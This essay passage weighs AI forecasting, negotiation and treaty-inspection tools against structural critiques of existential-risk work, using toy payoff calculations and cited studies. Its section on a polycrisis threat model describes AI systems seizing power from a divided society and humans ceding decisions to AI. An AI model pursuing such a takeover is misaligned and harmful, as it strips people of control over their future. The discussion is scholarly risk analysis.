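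AI forecasts of war or carbon emissions fail the first rule, because a correct forecast has no effect until somebody with authority acts on it, which took months in the case of Somalia's 2011 famine. They partly meet the second. Anyone can score a forecast's accuracy, but its benefit is hard to see, because a warning may prevent the war it predicts. On the third, language models and scoring methods give researchers a technical core to improve, which helps explain why AI forecasters have advanced so quickly. Nothing comparable exists for preventing wars. AI is therefore a good way to make forecasts more accurate but a poor way to prevent war.

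A forecast comes closer to meeting the first rule when an agency has agreed in advance to act on it, as with the flood payments in Bangladesh. Without that agreement, the forecast does not commit anyone to act.

The rules don't exclude every climate technology. *Sucking carbon out of the air* (Jones, 2008) reports that Sarewitz and Nelson favoured removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. A machine can capture the gas no matter who emitted it, and nobody has to change their habits. But progress has been slow. Scientific American's *Carbon-Reduction Plans Rely on Tech That Doesn't Exist* describes the Orca plant in Iceland, which captured about 4,000 tons a year at $600 to $1,000 a ton. Microsoft alone produced nearly 14 million tons in 2021. Offsetting that would take about 3,500 such plants and cost at least $8.4 billion a year.

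Part of the difficulty is technical, but the rules also leave out who pays. People have a reason to buy a vaccine because it protects them, whereas removing a tonne of carbon dioxide benefits everyone, so each country would rather another paid. Countries are then left disputing who should pay, which is the same social problem the machine was supposed to avoid.

### Causes that forecasts leave in place

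According to the structural critique, a few features of society create several risks at once. Rivalry between states leads them to keep nuclear arsenals and rush new military technology into use, and makes them less willing to share information about an outbreak. Companies keep the profits from dangerous activities while everyone bears the risk. Seventy-eight fossil fuel producers account for more than 70% of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, if emissions from burning a fuel are attributed to its producer. Concentrated power lets a few people take risks on behalf of everyone else. Inequality leaves many people without the means to withstand a disaster.

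Competition can also make the world more fragile without anyone intending it. A company that keeps spare stock pays for it every year and rarely needs it, so in ordinary years its leaner rivals do better. When a container ship blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, the disruption cost billions of dollars in lost trade. A good forecaster could have warned of this, but companies would still have had the same reasons to keep little spare stock.

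A small example shows why knowledge may not be enough. Two countries are deciding whether to race to build a dangerous weapon. If only one races, it gains an advantage worth 8 units and its rival loses 8. If both race, the advantages cancel out. Each country that races also adds five percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost each country 100 units, which is an expected cost of 5 to each. The results for one country are:

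| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0 | −13 |
| Country races | +3 | −10 |

Each country does 3 units better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and end up at −10, although both would prefer zero. A perfect forecast that racing brings a 10% chance of disaster doesn't help, because the payoffs in the table are for governments that already know this.

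A forecast would help if the governments had underestimated the danger. If each racer added nine points to the risk instead of the five they had assumed, racing would no longer benefit even a selfish country, and a convincing forecast could stop the race. Better prediction can therefore address the source of a risk when ignorance is part of the cause, but not when governments understand the danger and benefit from acting anyway.

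*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2018) criticises researchers for concentrating on hazards. It describes existential risk as the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure, and argues that humanity could decline through slow failures that nobody would list as a catastrophe. Its examples of vulnerabilities include absent or failing institutions and public distrust of the authorities.

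Suppose society faces five hazards, each with a 10% chance of occurring, and has a 10% chance of failing to contain any one that does. The overall chance of catastrophe is then about 5%. Eliminating one hazard lowers it to about 4%, while halving the chance of failure, a vulnerability shared by all five, lowers it to about 2.5%. The shared vulnerability is the better target here if somebody knows how to halve it, but governments have far more experience making vaccines than repairing public trust.

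Liu and colleagues accept that technical solutions may be indispensable for some risks, but they worry that politicians will seize on a simple measure, such as more capacity for making vaccines or subsidies for AI safety research, and skip the harder changes.

But technology can sometimes make social change easier. In 1987 governments agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they later agreed to eliminate most of them. Chemical companies could still profit by selling substitutes, so the agreement cost them much less than it otherwise would have. The treaty was still necessary, which fits Weinberg's more modest claim that technology gives reformers more options.

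### Who defines the risks?

Human and AI forecasters answer the questions that people choose to ask them. Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue in *Democratising Risk* that a small group with unusual values has shaped the study of existential risk. They call the group's outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and identify three beliefs behind it: that technology could create posthuman beings with better lives than ours, that the best future contains as much wellbeing as possible, and that the far future should often take priority over the present.

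These beliefs affect how people define existential catastrophe. Under one influential definition, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches technological maturity, meaning close to the greatest possible productivity and control over nature. A fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would then belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Two forecasters, whether human or AI, could agree on every fact and still give very different probabilities of existential catastrophe because they were using different definitions.

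Cremer and Kemp support the claim that these values are rare with a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% of them men. That survey is weak evidence about risk researchers, who may not be transhumanists. The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament provides better evidence, since many of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unrepresentative view isn't necessarily wrong, but they worry that relying on it alone is dangerous when people disagree about both facts and morals.

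They call one of the dangers "response risk", the chance that a response to a feared catastrophe does more harm than good. For example, fear of extinction could persuade people to accept emergency powers that a government then keeps. They also argue that the techno-utopian approach suits elites who are adding to the risks. Funding may influence research in more ordinary ways. Lalitha Sundaram, in a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk*, reports that Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment provides over £8.5 million to more than 50 universities.

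Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study catastrophes separately from the ethics of extinction, state their assumptions openly and involve the public in judging risks. Forecasters can do the first fairly easily, because the probability that a pandemic kills a tenth of humanity doesn't depend on anyone's ethical views about extinction. Choosing which questions deserve attention still depends on values. In an earlier article, Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the relations between science and society, proposed "technologies of humility", methods for governments to examine how experts frame a problem, who is vulnerable, who gains and loses, and what people have learned. Woodhouse and Sarewitz (2007), in *Science policies for reducing societal inequities*, likewise ask whether new technology in unequal societies mostly benefits the rich and powerful. A team building an AI famine forecaster could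 ask the same about its own system, since grain traders may act on the forecasts before aid agencies do.

### Does faith in future technology delay action?

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when one expects protection from the consequences. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2021) raises this concern about climate change, warning that it is risky to assume a future breakthrough will solve the problem. An article in The New Republic suggests that many people are motivated by a wish to avoid personal, political and economic sacrifices. Expecting a very capable AI to find the answer gives people an even more general excuse, because they do not have to name any particular technology.

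In *The last thing we should talk about* (Life Itself), the physicist David MacKay worried that discussing the capture of carbon dioxide from the air "might promote inaction today". He still wanted governments to fund the research, because capture might be the last defence if people fail to adopt cheaper measures.

Whether hope for a technical fix does harm overall depends on how much people relax their other efforts in response. Suppose a government plans to cut emissions by 40 million tonnes a year. It then learns of a machine that has a 30% chance of eventually removing 20 million tonnes a year, or 6 million on average. If the government relaxes its target by 5 million tonnes, the climate is still slightly better off on average, but if it relaxes the target by 10 million, the climate is worse off on average. In both cases, the most likely result is that the machine fails and the extra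 emissions remain in the atmosphere.

Experiments on how people respond to climate technology have given mixed results. In a German experiment reported in 2016 by Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz, participants who had learned about cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere spent more of their money on offsetting emissions than others did, apparently because the idea alarmed them. In 2017 Campbell-Arvai and colleagues found that learning about carbon removal could make climate change seem less threatening, which slightly weakened support for cutting emissions. A frightening technology may therefore have the opposite effect to a reassuring one. Neither experiment was about AI, but the second is probably the better guide to its effect, because people who talk about AI solving climate change usually present it as reassuring.

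Both experiments also studied members of the public, but the charge is mainly about governments and companies. *Scientific American* reports that many carbon plans rely on unproven technology. We would expect this if hope were causing delay, but a government that didn't want to cut emissions might have found another excuse.

Cooling the planet with particles would also connect the climate to other risks. The particles fall out of the atmosphere, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. If a war or an economic collapse stopped the flights, temperatures would rise quickly, just when countries were least able to cope.

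### Tools for negotiation and trust

The most direct reply to the structural critique is that AI can also address social causes. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) divides useful tools into three groups. Some would help people understand what is happening, such as forecasting and fact-checking systems. Others would target a particular danger, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA or automating AI safety research. The third group would address social causes by helping people cooperate.

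Negotiations often fail because there is too little time, there are too many parties, or each side wants to hide too much. Suppose one country would accept a limit of 300 missiles or more, and its rival would accept 350 or fewer. Any limit between 300 and 350 would suit both. But the first country says it needs 400, the second says it cannot go above 250, and the talks collapse. If both countries told an AI mediator in confidence what they would really accept, it could propose 325.

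Each side also has a reason to exaggerate to the mediator. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own limit, and a deal may or may not be worthwhile, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. Better software can't overcome this problem, but AI could still help a great deal when time and complexity are the obstacles, for instance by searching thousands of possible agreements among forty countries.

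Checking whether countries keep their promises looks more promising. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest AI arms inspectors that could examine secret sites and report only whether a country had broken the treaty. In the example of the weapons race, suppose both countries agree to hold back, and each will start racing if it catches the other cheating. A country that cheats without being caught gains 3 units. If its rival finds out and joins the race, the cheater ends up at −10. With a probability *d* of detection, the expected result of cheating is

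3(1 − *d*) − 10*d* = 3 − 13*d*.

This is negative once *d* exceeds about 23%. Fairly modest monitoring has therefore made it worthwhile for both countries to keep the agreement, even though neither has become less selfish or more friendly. This counters the claim that technical tools can't affect rivalry.

An AI inspector can help verify an agreement only if both countries want one and trust the inspector. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles, and each let the other's inspectors monitor one of its missile plants. The inspections made the treaty easier to accept, but political change in Moscow had come first. In 2019 the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating. Governments would also have to agree on who builds and controls an AI inspector, which is at least as sensitive as deciding who controls a shared forecaster.

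Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that people should start building these tools now. Companies will eventually make whatever is profitable, but a determined group might bring a less profitable tool forward by months or even years. It could collect training data, design performance tests, persuade AI companies to devote computing power to the tool, or prepare institutions to use it. When AI is advancing quickly, a few months could determine whether a protective tool arrives before the danger it is meant to counter. A group can also speed up a useful tool without the agreement usually needed to slow down a dangerous one.

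One estimate is that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should make such tools a focus now, and that more than half might eventually work on related projects. The 30% is a judgement rather than a calculation. A reader could accept the whole argument for these tools and still prefer 10%, for example because the field also needs people who can persuade governments to use them.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt themselves warn that tools for cooperation can do harm. A small group could use them to gain and keep power. Tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort opponents through credible threats, or lead humanity to lock in a decision before it is wise enough to make it.

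They also expect AI to make some current work obsolete, so it may make sense to postpone certain tasks until they take less effort. This is reasonable when delay does little harm, as with tidying a database. Acemoglu worries about people applying the same reasoning to emissions, which accumulate in the meantime.

### When AI is one of the causes

The tools come from the same technology that creates some of the risks. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes how harms from AI could combine into an existential catastrophe, even if no single system tried to seize power at the start. In this scenario, AI causes several distinct harms, these make each other much worse, and the total is large enough to destroy humanity's long-term prospects.

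The harms include cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, easier access to biological weapons, accidents, unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. Bales describes four ways in which they could weaken a society's ability to deal with its problems:

- Unemployment and inequality could lead to unrest and weaken the state.
- Repeated emergencies could use up money, staff and public patience.
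- Rich people could buy protection from the harms, which would leave the most powerful with little reason to act.
- Disinformation and rapid change could stop people from agreeing on what is happening.

Suppose existing crises take up 70% of a government's capacity to respond. If AI-related emergencies add 20 percentage points, the government can still cope. It can also cope if AI instead reduces its capacity by 15%, since the existing crises then take up 82% of what remains. But if both happen, the demands reach 106% of the remaining capacity, and the government can no longer handle even the problems it used to manage. A pandemic unrelated to AI could then do far more damage.

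Bales sees three routes from a polycrisis to existential catastrophe. A few people or states could gain lasting control over everyone else. Competition could push governments and companies to hand so many decisions to AI systems that no human was really in charge. Or AI systems could seize power from a society too divided to stop them. Bales thinks such a takeover is more plausible during a polycrisis than today, because AI systems might already hold much of the power and people would find it harder to organise resistance.

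Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to deserve study, and deliberately concentrates on harm, leaving out most of what could go right. For example, AI might help defenders against cyberattacks more than attackers, or strengthen governments. A dramatic accident could also lead to stricter rules that prevent other harms, which resembles Smith's "polysolution". The model therefore gives no probability and, like other accounts of polycrisis, doesn't establish that the damaging interactions will outweigh the helpful ones.

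One weakness in the hope of fixing social problems with AI is that negotiation tools and treaty inspectors need functioning governments that can agree on basic facts. If AI damages those governments first, the tools may arrive too late to help. Bales tentatively suggests giving priority to preventing concentrations of power and protecting society's ability to think and act together. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want something similar from their tools, so the two papers disagree less about aims than about whether AI is likely to help achieve them.

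The same system can also reduce one risk while increasing another. Liu and colleagues give the example of AI surveillance. It could help catch someone engineering a pandemic, but also help a dictatorship find its opponents. If it revealed where a country hid its nuclear weapons, that country might fear losing them and be quicker to use them in a crisis.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

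Several parts of the dispute are about facts. To learn whether AI inspectors could detect enough cheating, researchers could have a team hide violations at a real site and measure how often an AI system finds them. To test the moral-hazard charge, they could tell some people that AI will probably solve climate change and compare their support for a carbon tax with that of people who were not told. Governments' behaviour is harder to test, but researchers could check whether governments that expect the most from future technology have weaker short-term targets than otherwise similar governments.

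The critics are probably right that rivalry and inequality contribute to many risks, but trying to reduce them may not be the best use of money. Suppose a campaign for political reform has a 2% chance of halving the overall risk of catastrophe, while a monitoring tool has a 50% chance of reducing it by 3%. On average, the campaign reduces the risk by 1% and the tool by 1.5%. If the campaign's chance of success were 4%, it would do better than the tool. Nobody can estimate such a chance to within two percentage points, so people tend to rely on their general view of whether politics or technology is easier to change. Political and technical changes can also depend on each other, as the ozone treaty shows.

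Other parts of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose AI surveillance would lower the chance of an engineered pandemic this century from 2% to 1%, but raise the chance of a lasting worldwide dictatorship from 1% to 1.5%. Even if an excellent forecaster supplied all four numbers, people would still disagree about whether to accept the trade, because they differ over how bad a dictatorship is compared with mass death and how much the lives of people not yet born should count. They would also disagree about who should decide. Sundaram argues against treating surveillance as a single solution to dangerous science, partly because technologies and the people who make them are not politically neutral. A government that already wanted to watch its citizens would have a reason to prefer a forecast that justified surveillance.
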